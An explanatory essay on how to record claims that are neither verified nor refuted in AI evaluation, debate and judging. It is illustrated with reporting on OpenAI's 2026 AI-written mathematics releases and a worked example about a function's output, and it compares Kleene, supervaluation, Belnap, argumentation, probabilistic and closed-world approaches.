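# Handling claims that are neither verified nor refuted in AI evaluation and debate

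## What does it mean for a claim to be neither verified nor refuted?

An unsettled claim is one that nobody has verified or refuted with the evidence gathered and effort spent so far. Verifying a claim means supporting it with evidence that meets the standard in use, which may be a proof, a passed check or a judge's acceptance. Refuting it means contradicting it with evidence that meets the same standard. Most claims worth arguing about are unsettled at some point. They matter in work on artificial intelligence because AI systems now produce claims faster than people can check them, and because the people who check AI systems often have to record a verdict before they have enough evidence for one.

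### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, addressing 372 open problems, in a public repository. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was supplying formal versions of "many of the proofs" in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. The repository includes a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website.

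OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error broke an argument in one of them, and with it the construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Little seems to have changed since. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from 29 November, still reports three withdrawals, though it relies on reporting from October. It quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

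Even a Lean certificate shows only that the proof establishes the statement as somebody wrote it in Lean. A person still has to check that this statement matches the conjecture named in the title. The company noze explained this limit in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), when OpenAI published a smaller batch of results in August. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the match for the new results.

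The amount of work that takes varies a lot. One manuscript contains a 199-page argument that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement of the result is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mismatch. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, did have a mismatch. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that its Lean code does not correspond to the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* recounts. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper, so the theorem may be proved even though the published argument for it remains unsettled.

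### Truth and standing

In one of the three withdrawn manuscripts, the model argued that Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds (certain objects in algebraic geometry) are algebraic. Between 6 and 7 October, the evidence people held changed, but nothing about eightfolds did. A claim's standing depends on the evidence, so it can change overnight without any change in the claim's truth, which depends on its subject.

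The sign error refuted the claim that this argument proves the theorem. It left the theorem without a proof from these manuscripts but did not disprove it, so the withdrawal does not mean that the theorem is false.

Whether a claim counts as verified also depends on who has the evidence. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. A committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct. OpenAI says it has finished formalising the proof in Lean, so the claim may well count as verified inside the company, but it is unsettled for everyone else.

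Research mathematics makes an awkward running example, so here is a smaller one. A programmer claims: "this function never returns a negative number." She has run 200 tests and all of them passed. She has no proof, and nobody has found a counterexample. If the standard is a proof, her claim is unsettled. So is its negation, "some input gives a negative number", although exactly one of the two sentences is true. A rule that counted every unproven claim as false would count both of them false. (If her team had agreed that 200 passed tests are enough, the same evidence would verify the claim. The question "is it verified?" has no answer until somebody names the standard.)

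A single bad input would refute the original sentence and verify its negation. Good inputs would verify the original and refute the negation only if the tests covered every possible input.

A claim's standing depends on whether there is evidence for it that meets the standard, and whether there is evidence against it that meets the same standard. Bilateral evaluation means answering these two yes-or-no questions separately and recording both answers, which gives four possible standings.

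| Standing | Adequate evidence for? | Adequate evidence against? | In the case of the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes | No | A proof covers every input |
| Refutation only | No | Yes | Somebody finds an input that gives −7 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | There is a proof, and also a recorded run with a negative result |
| Neither | No | No | 200 passed tests, no proof, no counterexample |

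A claim can be both verified and refuted, even though no claim is true and false at once, because evidence is fallible or may be about something slightly different from what people took it to be about. Java's absolute-value function is an example. In mathematics, an absolute value is never negative, and the proof is trivial. But Java's ordinary integers have 32 bits, and the smallest of them, −2,147,483,648, has no positive counterpart that fits, so Java returns the same negative number. The proof covers mathematical integers rather than the machine integers Java uses, which is much the same problem as Lean code that doesn't match its paper. Logicians have built some systems that keep all four standings (verified, refuted, both and neither) apart and others that merge some of them.

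### Why a claim stays unsettled

The label "neither" doesn't tell anyone what to do next, because claims get there by different routes. At least five are worth separating.

Sometimes a claim is neither verified nor refuted because nobody has looked for the evidence. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't personally know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. Such a claim needs somebody to look, which often takes little effort.

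Searching hard and finding nothing is different from not searching, and how much it differs depends on the search. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published results on 372. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too. These would be informative about the model, but would provide very little evidence about the conjectures unless we also knew how often the model succeeds on similarly difficult problems that have a proof within reach.

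The function's 200 tests are a weak search of the same kind, and we can calculate how weak. Suppose the programmer drew her inputs at random from all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) 32-bit integers, and that, as in Java, exactly one of them gives a negative result. Her chance of testing that input was about 1 in 21 million. The tests are better evidence against frequent failures. If a share *p* of inputs gave negative results, all 200 tests would pass with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 1.5%. So she has decent grounds for claiming that fewer than 1.5% of inputs fail, but not much for claiming that none do. A stronger search would help, as would one with a known chance of finding a counterexample if one exists.

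A third route is conflicting evidence. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results from the October release. The model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, as 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опублікувала 722 математичні роботи, але вчені вже знайшли в них помилки* reports. One OpenAI model has written a proof and another has dismissed the result, and neither output is strong evidence without further checking. If a model's output were enough to verify or refute a claim, this result would have the standing "both". Mathematicians don't accept it as enough, so on this evidence the result has the standing "neither". Asking five more models probably wouldn't help much, since they may share the same blind spots. Pointing to the line where the proof fails would settle whether the proof works, and a Lean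 proof of the right statement would settle the result itself.

Some claims could be settled in principle, but checking them takes more expert time than is available. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts close to his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), and he warned that acceptance would take time. The same difficulty had appeared in February, when OpenAI ran a model on the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof. The company conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". Scientific American reported that experts were questioning some credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the answers came out, and that proper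 vetting would take days.

The October results also depend on one another. The 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, and both were unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Even if a referee accepts every line of the proof, the theorem isn't verified until those two results are.

More time or a faster check helps with a claim like this. The time needed can vary sharply with the function's inputs. If the function takes one 32-bit integer, a computer can try all 4.3 billion inputs in a short time, which amounts to a proof. If it takes two 64-bit integers, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, which is too many to test, so someone will have to reason about the code.

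Finally, a claim can be too vague for any evidence to settle. When OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that it was hard to tell what the company claimed to have proved. "Existence" might mean existence in a small finite volume or in the whole of four-dimensional space, and those are different theorems. A commenter persuaded him that OpenAI appeared to mean the whole space, which is what the official prize problem asks for, but that reading was inferred from a press release.

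The remedy here is to restate the claim more precisely. Each precise version can then be true or false, and can be separately classed as verified, refuted, or neither. The programmer's sentence is slightly imprecise too, because many languages have a "negative zero" and she hasn't said whether it counts.

A claim can be neither verified nor refuted for several reasons at once. The Yang–Mills claim was vague, outsiders had no proof to look at, and few of them would have had time to check one that was 1,147 pages long.

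### Debates, judges and reports

Three practices in AI safety and evaluation run into unsettled claims all the time, and all three push towards a yes or a no.

In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who is a person or a model weaker than the debaters. The hope is that a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone can still tell which debater has the better case, because each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Debate can also be used for training, where the winner earns a reward at the loser's expense, so each debate needs a winner. In a debate about the function, the prover, who makes and defends the claim, says the function is never negative and has 200 passed tests. The challenger, who disputes the claim, can't show an input that makes the function negative. If the judge must choose between true and false, either verdict will be something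 neither debater has established. Debate rules differ in how they handle this case.

An AI judge is a model that decides a debate, or grades a claim, an answer or a proof on its own, in place of a slower and more expensive human expert. The pressure to grade everything as right or wrong comes mostly from averaging the grades into an accuracy score, where "can't tell" has no obvious place. Some scales are finer. For example, the prompts on *10 Problems*, a website with machine attempts at mathematical problems, require the solving model to report one of five statuses, from "Solved" through major and minor partial results to "Documented Failure" and "No Progress". A separate prompt is for a model acting as an expert grader. But the five statuses measure how far the solver got, and a conjecture on which it made no progress may still be true, false or badly stated.

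In an evaluation report, a developer or outside tester describes what an AI system can do, how it behaves and what the tests showed. Readers usually have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release the system, even when the evidence is inconclusive. Qualifications also tend to get dropped as a finding is repeated. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the October results, while International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. *OpenAI Math Collection*, the catalogue on Fortnow's website, labels the results more carefully, but its label also has only two values, since a family of results either has a Lean badge or lacks one. A family without a badge may contain anything from a theorem that an expert would accept after an afternoon's reading to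 a proof with a fatal error. In a report on the programmer's function, the accurate sentence is "200 tests, no negative output, no proof", but one careless summary could turn that into "the function never returns a negative number".

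## What can two, three or four truth values record?

A grader marks a claim with a value from a fixed set, and that set limits what a reader can later learn from the mark. The smallest set has two values, true and false. Larger sets add "undecided", record support and refutation separately, or use numbers between 0 and 1. The programmer's claim, X, is "this function never returns a negative number", and its negation, not-X, is "some input gives a negative number". The function has passed 200 tests, but there is no proof of X and no counterexample. X gets a different mark under each set.

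### Two values

Classical logic gives every sentence one of two values and computes the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, "A or B" takes the larger, and "not A" is 1 minus the value of A. X has one of these values, but the person grading it doesn't know which.

Suppose she marks X "false" because nobody has proved it. This is the default-false convention, which is sound only under certain conditions. The rule for negation then makes not-X true, so her record now includes the claim that a bad input exists, although nobody has found one. If she marks both X and not-X false, the rule for "or" makes "X or not-X" false, although one of the two must hold. In both cases, a reader who sees "false" beside X can't tell whether somebody saw the function return −7 or whether nobody has proved X.

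Two marks, "verified" and "not verified", are enough if X and not-X each get their own line. An unsettled claim then has "not verified" on both lines, and a refuted claim has "verified" on the line for its negation. The Polish logician Roman Suszko argued in the 1970s that all many-valued logics are two-valued underneath in roughly this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* gives a three-valued example in which the third value becomes the case where neither the sentence nor its negation is "true". But we can no longer compute a compound's mark from the marks on its parts. If X, not-X and "the moon is made of cheese" are all marked "not verified", "X or not-X" is still verified by logic alone, while "X or the moon is made of cheese" is not.

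### Strong and weak Kleene logic

A third value, "undecided", records that pattern in a single mark and makes it possible again to compute the value of a compound from its parts. The American logician Stephen Kleene introduced the best-known tables in 1938 for computations that never produce an output on some inputs. In both versions of the tables, "not" swaps true and false and leaves undecided unchanged, but the versions differ in when one undecided part makes the whole compound undecided. T, F and U stand for true, false and undecided, and the order of the two parts doesn't affect the result.

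| A | B | A and B (strong) | A and B (weak) | A or B (strong) | A or B (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | F | T | T |
| F | F | F | F | F | F |
| T | U | U | U | T | U |
| F | U | F | U | U | U |
| U | U | U | U | U | U |

In strong Kleene logic, "A and B" is false if either part is false, and "A or B" is true if either part is true, even when the other part is undecided. In weak Kleene logic, one undecided part makes the whole undecided.

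Suppose a short report makes five claims about the function: it compiles, it returns 0 for the input 0, it accepts negative inputs, it runs in under a millisecond, and it never returns a negative number. The first three are true. The fourth is false, because a timing run took three milliseconds. The fifth is undecided. Asking whether everything in the report is correct amounts to joining the five claims with "and". We can ask the same question again after the programmer deletes the claim about speed.

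| Rule | Three true, one false, one undecided | Three true, one undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided counts as false | False | False |
| Undecided counts as true | False | True |
| Weak Kleene | Undecided | Undecided |
| Strong Kleene | False | Undecided |

Only strong Kleene logic matches what we actually know. The longer report contains an error, and no later discovery about negative numbers can rescue it. The shorter one might be entirely correct. Default-false grading gives both reports the same mark, and so does weak Kleene logic, which also hides a known error behind an open question. (None of these rules replaces a simple count. A report with one false claim and a report with five false claims both come out false.)

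Weak and strong Kleene logic correspond to two ways of running a computation. The logician Melvin Fitting, in *Kleene's Three Valued Logics and Their Children*, compares weak Kleene logic to most versions of the programming language Pascal, which evaluate every component before the whole, so the whole never finishes if one component doesn't. Strong Kleene logic corresponds to checking the components in parallel and stopping as soon as one is found to be false.

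In an in-between version, which Fitting names after the language Lisp, the computer checks the claims from left to right. It stops with "false" if it reaches a false claim first and gets stuck if it reaches an undecided one first. A reviewer who won't move on from a claim until she has settled it follows this rule. Her verdict on the five-claim report depends on whether the claim about speed comes before or after the claim about negative numbers, which is a flaw in a grading rule.

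According to Fitting, Kleene's third value means "undefined", not a probability of one half. Kleene therefore required that, in his tables, settling an undecided part could change the whole from undecided to true or false, but never from true to false or the reverse. Both versions meet this condition. Default-false grading doesn't, because a proof of the last claim would change the shorter report from "false" to "true", as if somebody had overturned an earlier finding.

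Weak Kleene logic is still useful for claims too vague to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a reading of its third value as "junk", meaning that the sentence makes no sense. If the programmer's fifth claim had been "the function is robust", with no indication of what "robust" means, it would be reasonable to refuse to grade the whole report until she defined the word. This reading suits X badly, because X is clear enough and only lacks evidence.

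### "X or not-X"

In strong Kleene logic, if X is undecided then so is not-X, and the table makes "X or not-X" undecided too. But we know without running a test that the function either has a bad input or doesn't, so "X or not-X" should be true. Likewise, "X and not-X" comes out undecided when it should be false. More generally, if every basic claim is undecided, then every compound built from those claims with "and", "or" and "not" is also undecided. Strong Kleene logic therefore has no logical truths.

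This happens because the truth tables use only the claims' marks as input. The rule for "or" therefore gives the same result for two undecided claims whether they are unrelated or each is the negation of the other.

Van Fraassen (1966), in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, found a way to allow a truth-value gap in X without one in "X or not-X". His examples were sentences about things that don't exist, such as "Pegasus has a white hind leg", which he thought there was no good reason to call true or false. His method fills the gaps with true or false in every possible way, evaluates each sentence classically under each filling, and keeps a sentence's value only if it is the same under all of them. He called the result a supervaluation. For the function, there are two ways to fill the gap.

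| Sentence | If no input gives a negative number | If some input does | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | True | False | No value |
| not-X | False | True | No value |
| X or not-X | True | True | True |
| X and not-X | False | False | False |

Supervaluation gives the five-claim report the same grades as strong Kleene logic. The report is false with the claim about speed and has no value without it. The two methods differ only where claims are logically connected, which is common in practice. A referee who accepts every line of the October proof, which relies on two unconfirmed results, has verified only the statement "if the two results hold, the theorem holds". Strong Kleene logic can't record this because it treats "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q", which is undecided when P and Q are both undecided. With supervaluation, she would list the eight ways the two results and the theorem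 could be true or false, and strike out the one where both results are true and the theorem is false. The if-then statement is true in all seven that remain.

The drawback is that the mark for a compound claim no longer follows from the marks of its parts, so someone has to keep track of which combinations of truth values are still possible. Fifty unsettled claims have about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to list one by one, although software can often reason about them without listing them.

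One can also object that "X or not-X" should be marked "undecided". If "true" in a report means that somebody can point to the proof or to the bad input, then "X or not-X" can't yet be marked "true", because nobody can do that for either half. Mathematicians who insist on constructive proofs take this view of "or" in general. It seems too strict for a report about a function, where readers mostly want to know what they can rely on. But the objection does show that a supervaluation gives neither side of a debate anything to use, since the judge learns only that one of the two debaters is right, which she already knew.

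### Belnap's four values

So far "undecided" has covered both a lack of evidence about X and good evidence on both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows that the same strong Kleene tables work whether the third value means "neither true nor false" or "both true and false". A reader who sees a single third mark therefore can't tell which was meant.

The American philosopher Nuel Belnap kept them apart. Belnap (2019), in *How a Computer Should Think*, a reprint of a paper from 1977, considered a computer that collects information from several people who may contradict one another. For each claim the computer stores what people have told it. In the terms used here, that is the pair of answers from bilateral evaluation, with "verified?" first and "refuted?" second, so "no, no" means neither. Belnap's contribution is a set of rules for combining such pairs:

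- "Not A" swaps the two answers.
- "A and B" is verified if both parts are verified, and refuted if at least one part is refuted.
- "A or B" is verified if at least one part is verified, and refuted if both parts are refuted.

The programmer's X is "no, no". Java's absolute-value function is "yes, yes", because a proof seems to cover it and a recorded run gave a negative output. If we remove "both", the rules reduce to strong Kleene logic, so the two versions of the five-claim report get the marks "refutation only" and "neither". If the last claim in the shorter report were "both" instead, the whole report would be "both". The person in charge would then know to compare the proof with the run rather than order more tests.

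The rules also stop a contradiction from spreading. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. For example, "the absolute value is never negative" implies "the absolute value is never negative, or all 722 manuscripts are correct". The recorded run refutes the first half of that sentence, so the second half seems to follow. Under Belnap's rules, the "or" sentence is verified only because its first half is, and evidence against the first half doesn't create any evidence for the second, so the status of the claim about the manuscripts doesn't change.

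The drawback of this protection is that it blocks the inference "A or B; not A; therefore B", which is how people usually find bugs. If the fault is in the parser or in the function, and it isn't in the parser, then it is in the function. Belnap's logic doesn't allow that inference as a general rule, because A might be one of the claims with evidence on both sides. A programmer who is sure that A isn't such a claim can still draw the conclusion, but she is relying on an assumption that the logic doesn't supply.

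Some combinations of Belnap's values also give odd results. When "and" joins a claim marked "both" to a claim marked "neither", the whole is marked "refutation only". It is refuted because somebody has refuted the first claim, and it isn't verified because nobody has verified the second. Anyone who reads only the summary mark would miss the conflict over the first claim, which is a good reason to keep the marks of the individual claims next to any overall grade. "X or not-X" is also still "neither" when X is "neither", so Belnap's values don't remove the need for supervaluation.

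The pair separates "no evidence" from "conflicting evidence" only as well as the person or model filling it in does. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) puts the two questions to a language model. In one example, the model answered "no, no" to the claim that the discovery of America took place in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered America. A judge with a looser standard of evidence could have answered "yes, yes" because of the same disagreement. The paper also allows each question a third answer, for replies that time out or ignore the instructions, which makes nine possible pairs.

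The number of values grows fast when graders report to other graders. Suppose one judge marks a claim "support only" and another marks it "both". If a chief judge merges these into "both", she loses the fact that one judge found nothing against the claim. To keep every such combination of reports, she needs sixteen values, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* shows for a network of computers. Anyone collecting reports from several chief judges needs 65,536. In practice, it's surely easier to keep a list of who reported what.

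### Arguments that attack each other

Debates produce arguments and replies to arguments, so it may be more natural to grade those than to grade claims directly. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a very simple way to do this in 1995. His argumentation frameworks ignore what the arguments are about and keep only a list of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Martin Caminada later expressed the theory with three labels:

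- An argument is *in* if all its attackers are out. An argument with no attackers is therefore in.
- An argument is *out* if at least one of its attackers is in.
- An argument is *undecided* otherwise.

The dispute over Java's absolute-value function involves three arguments. Argument A is that there is a proof that absolute values are never negative, so whoever recorded the negative output made a mistake. Argument B is that there is a recorded run with a negative output, so the proof doesn't apply to this code. Argument D is that the proof and the test log are both fine as they stand. A and B attack each other, and both attack D. There are three ways to label these arguments without breaking the rules.

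| Labelling | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prevails | In | Out | Out |
| B prevails | Out | In | Out |
| Neither prevails | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

A cautious judge would choose the last row, called the grounded labelling, because it commits her to the least. But D is out in both of the other rows, so D loses whichever side is right. The grounded labelling leaves D undecided because it depends only on the labels of D's two attackers, and not on the fact that one of them has to win. Strong Kleene logic leaves "X or not-X" undecided for the same reason. Checking every labelling in which one side wins is the counterpart of a supervaluation.

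The deadlock ends when someone adds an argument C: "The proof is about unbounded integers, and Java's have 32 bits." C attacks A, and no argument attacks C. So C is in, A is out, B is in because its only attacker is out, and D is out. This is now the only possible labelling.

In Dung's theory, "undecided" means that a conflict between arguments hasn't been resolved, which is narrower than a lack of evidence. If the programmer argues "200 tests passed, so the function never returns a negative number" and nobody answers her, her argument is labelled "in", because arguments are accepted by default. Once a colleague replies that 200 tests would almost certainly miss a single bad input, and she has no answer, her argument is labelled "out". It is never labelled "undecided", although the claim about the function was unsettled the whole time.

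To grade X itself, we need a further step, which counts X as verified if some argument for X is in and as refuted if some argument for not-X is in. After the colleague's reply, no argument on either side is in, so X gets "no, no" in Belnap's scheme. This is right because defeating an argument for X does not supply an argument against X, though a judge who skips this step can easily confuse the two.

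### Probabilities, intervals and belief functions

All of these schemes treat 200 passed tests the same as no tests, as long as neither meets the standard. A probability can reflect the difference. Suppose the programmer starts with a probability of 0.5 for X and assumes that, if the function is faulty, every failure rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. A faulty function would then pass 200 random tests with probability 1/201, so passing them raises her probability for X to about 0.995. If she instead expects a faulty function to fail on exactly one of the 4.3 billion possible inputs, such a function would nearly always pass the tests, and her probability rises only to about 0.50000001.

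So the same tests and the same starting point can leave her almost certain or exactly where she began, depending on how she thinks functions go wrong. A reader who gets only the final number can't see the tests, the starting point or the assumption that produced it.

A probability of 0.5 is especially hard to interpret. It can mean that strong evidence on the two sides cancels out, or that there is no evidence. Consider a coin. Somebody who has never seen it tossed, and who regards every bias as equally likely, gives heads a probability of 0.5. So does somebody with the same initial view who has seen 500 heads and 500 tails. Now both watch ten heads in a row. The newcomer moves to 11/12, or about 0.92, and the other observer to 511/1012, or about 0.505. Their full probability distributions over the coin's bias were different all along, but the single number 0.5 was the same. (With a one-off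 claim such as X the difference is less visible. An independent piece of evidence that favours X by ten to one moves anybody from 0.5 to 10/11. What differs is how much cheap evidence is still waiting for someone to collect it.)

An interval can distinguish the two situations. If the programmer can't choose between her two assumptions about faulty functions, she can report that the probability of X lies between 0.5 and 0.995. The interval would be narrow and close to 0.5 if the evidence were balanced and well understood, and wide if there were hardly any evidence.

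Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, do something similar by letting a person hold back part of her belief. She divides a total of 1 among "X", "not-X" and "X or not-X, I can't say which". With no evidence, she puts all of it on the last option, so her belief in X and her belief in not-X are both zero. With balanced evidence, she puts 0.5 on X and 0.5 on not-X.

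*Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, 2026) extends the idea to Belnap's values. It builds on work by Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad, which divides the total among belief, disbelief, conflict and uncertainty. The whole total goes to uncertainty when there is no evidence, and to conflict when the evidence conflicts perfectly. The numbers then measure how much evidence there is for a claim, so a person may have low values for both X and not-X, or high values for both. Borja Macías and colleagues add a mark for sentences whose information is reliable, and "X or not-X" holds again for any marked sentence. Their typical case is a mathematical conjecture. Someone may have no idea whether it holds and still know that it is either true or false, and not both.

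These refinements have drawbacks. An interval may not settle a decision. If the team's rule is to release the function when the probability of X exceeds 0.9, an interval from 0.5 to 0.995 doesn't determine whether to release it, and somebody has to add a rule for such cases. Evidence can also fail to narrow an interval. A person who wants to assume nothing might begin with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Evidence that favours X by a thousand to one raises each of those probabilities, but together they still cover the whole range, so she has learned nothing she can report. To make progress she has to rule out some probabilities in advance, even though she wanted to assume nothing.

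Combining belief functions can give unreasonable results when sources conflict. Suppose one reviewer is 99% sure that the compiler caused a bug, another is 99% sure that a library did, and each puts the remaining 1% on faulty hardware. Dempster's standard rule for combining their views discards everything they disagree about and rescales the rest. Hardware is the only cause that both of them allow, so it ends up with a belief of 100%. This is a version of a well-known example by Lotfi Zadeh. Defenders of the rule fairly reply that neither reviewer should have put exactly zero on the other's proposed cause, but a scheme for disputed claims will have to handle judgments from many overconfident reviewers.

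### Is a third value necessary?

Many Bayesians would say that the extra truth values are unnecessary. On their view, X is true or false, and "undecided" describes our knowledge of the function rather than the function itself. A person with a complete and consistent set of starting probabilities (a prior) can update on new evidence and act on the result. If readers want to know whether 0.5 reflects a lot of evidence or none, she can attach a record stating that 200 random inputs produced no negative output and that there is no proof. This record is more informative than any of the marks above, and using probabilities avoids the trouble with "X or not-X", since the probabilities of X and not-X always add up to 1.

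This reply seems mostly right. For a claim about frequencies, such as "fewer than 1.5% of inputs fail", a probability plus the record gives a reader everything a third value would, and more. But the reply relies on the record to provide what the third value was meant to provide. If a careless summary drops the record, "0.5" is no better than "undecided", and arguably worse because it looks like a measurement.

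It is harder to see how a probability could replace the mark "verified". A ticket in a million-ticket lottery has a probability of 0.999999 of losing, but before the draw nobody has verified that it will lose. If a claim counted as verified whenever its probability exceeded some threshold, say 0.9, then five independent claims with a probability of 0.95 each would all be verified. A report consisting of those five claims would not be, since the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. An evaluator would therefore have to give up either the threshold or the rule that a report is verified when all its claims are.

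The other difficulty is with the well-formed prior. The axioms of probability assign 1 to every logical truth. Whether the function ever returns a negative number follows from its code and the rules of the programming language, so a reasoner who knew both and fully obeyed the axioms would already give X a probability of 0 or 1. The programmer gives it 0.5 because she hasn't worked out the consequences of what she knows. The same is true of anyone who gives a probability to one of the 372 open problems. Such probabilities can still be useful, and one can check over many cases whether they are well calibrated, but the textbook argument for them doesn't cover mathematics or code, which are the source of a large share of unsettled claims.

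## When is it sound to treat an unproven claim as false?

Databases routinely treat unproven claims as false, usually without objection. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) used the example of an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, he concludes that it doesn't. He called this the closed-world assumption and summed it up as "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false". Under the open-world assumption, only what follows from the entries counts as known, so a missing entry leaves the question open.

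The closed-world assumption removes the need to record negative facts. In another of Reiter's examples, four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairs, and the database lists the four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student. Under the open-world assumption, we can't name anyone who doesn't teach student B, because no entry rules a teacher out. To get the expected answer (teachers c and d), we would have to enter the eight negative facts as well, and most databases would need far more negative facts than positive ones.

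Reiter states explicitly that leaving out the negative facts presumes total knowledge of the subject. If we didn't know whether teacher a taught student C, we couldn't leave that pair out, because a reader would take the omission to mean "no". Imielinski (1999), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a review of Reiter's paper, calls the two assumptions equally reasonable ways to interpret a database. That's fair as a point of logic, but the closed-world reading of any given database is safe only if its entries are complete.

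### Negation as failure

A program that answers questions by searching for proofs needs a rule for when to answer "no". Under the rule in Clark's *Negation as Failure* (1978), the program may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Clark showed that every conclusion drawn with this rule follows from a "completed" database, which adds the premise that each definition covers every case.

*Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on AI, illustrates this with electrical switches. The user lists the switches that are up, and the completion adds the premise that no other switch is up. The program can then conclude that an unlisted switch is down. That conclusion depends on the added premise, so somebody needs grounds for believing the premise.

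"Fails" here means that the search has finished without finding a proof. The textbook gives the example of a database whose only rule is "p if p". To prove p, the program must first prove p, so it loops forever and never reaches a conclusion. Stopping a search after an hour doesn't justify a "no" either. An open mathematical conjecture has infinitely many possible proofs, so nobody can try them all. When OpenAI's model didn't solve a problem, it had run out of time or approaches to try, which isn't failure in Clark's sense.

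The closed-world assumption also gives refuted claims the same answer as unproven ones. Reiter proved that, for a large class of databases, deleting every purely negative entry changes none of the closed-world answers. If a colleague refutes the programmer's claim and adds the refutation to a database of proven claims, the database's answers stay the same.

### Timetables and bug lists

If a timetable doesn't list a flight, we can infer that there is no such flight, because the airline decides which flights to run and publishes the timetable from the same plan. The airline also has a strong reason to list every flight, since passengers rarely book flights they can't find. But the inference covers only scheduled passenger flights in the current season, so an unlisted cargo plane may well fly from Vancouver to Toulouse.

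A list of known software bugs, by contrast, includes a bug only if somebody triggers it, recognises the output as wrong and reports it. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 80% and 50%, the list contains one bug in five. Inferring that there is no bug because none is listed is then a mistake, even if everybody who maintains the list is careful. Reading "open" on the Erdős problems website as "unsolved" was a similar mistake.

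It is sound to treat an unproven claim as false when the search or record is complete enough that evidence for the claim would have shown up if it were true. Completeness is a matter of degree, and we can calculate how confident a given search should make us that the claim is false.

### How much does finding nothing tell you?

Let *p* be the probability of the claim before the search, and let *d* be the probability that the search finds evidence for the claim if the claim is true. Assume for now that there are no false alarms, so a search never finds evidence for a false claim. There are two ways to find nothing. Either the claim is true and the search missed the evidence, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or the claim is false, which has probability 1 − *p*. The probability that the claim is true, given that the search found nothing, is therefore

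*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)).

| Probability before the search | After finding nothing, *d* = 0.2 | After finding nothing, *d* = 0.9 | After finding nothing, *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

If a bug was as likely as not to exist, its absence from the list that catches one bug in five lowers its probability only from 0.5 to about 0.44. A search that catches nine in ten would lower it to about 0.09. But if a claim's starting probability was 0.9, the same good search lowers it only to about 0.47, and anyone who then called the claim false would be wrong nearly half the time. If the starting probability was 0.1, even the poor search leaves it at about 0.08, mainly because the claim was already unlikely before the search.

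A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds of the claim by 1 − *d*. Ten independent searches with *d* = 0.2 multiply the odds by 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, which lowers them nearly as much as one search with *d* = 0.9. But if all ten searches share the same blind spot, the probability stays at 0.44.

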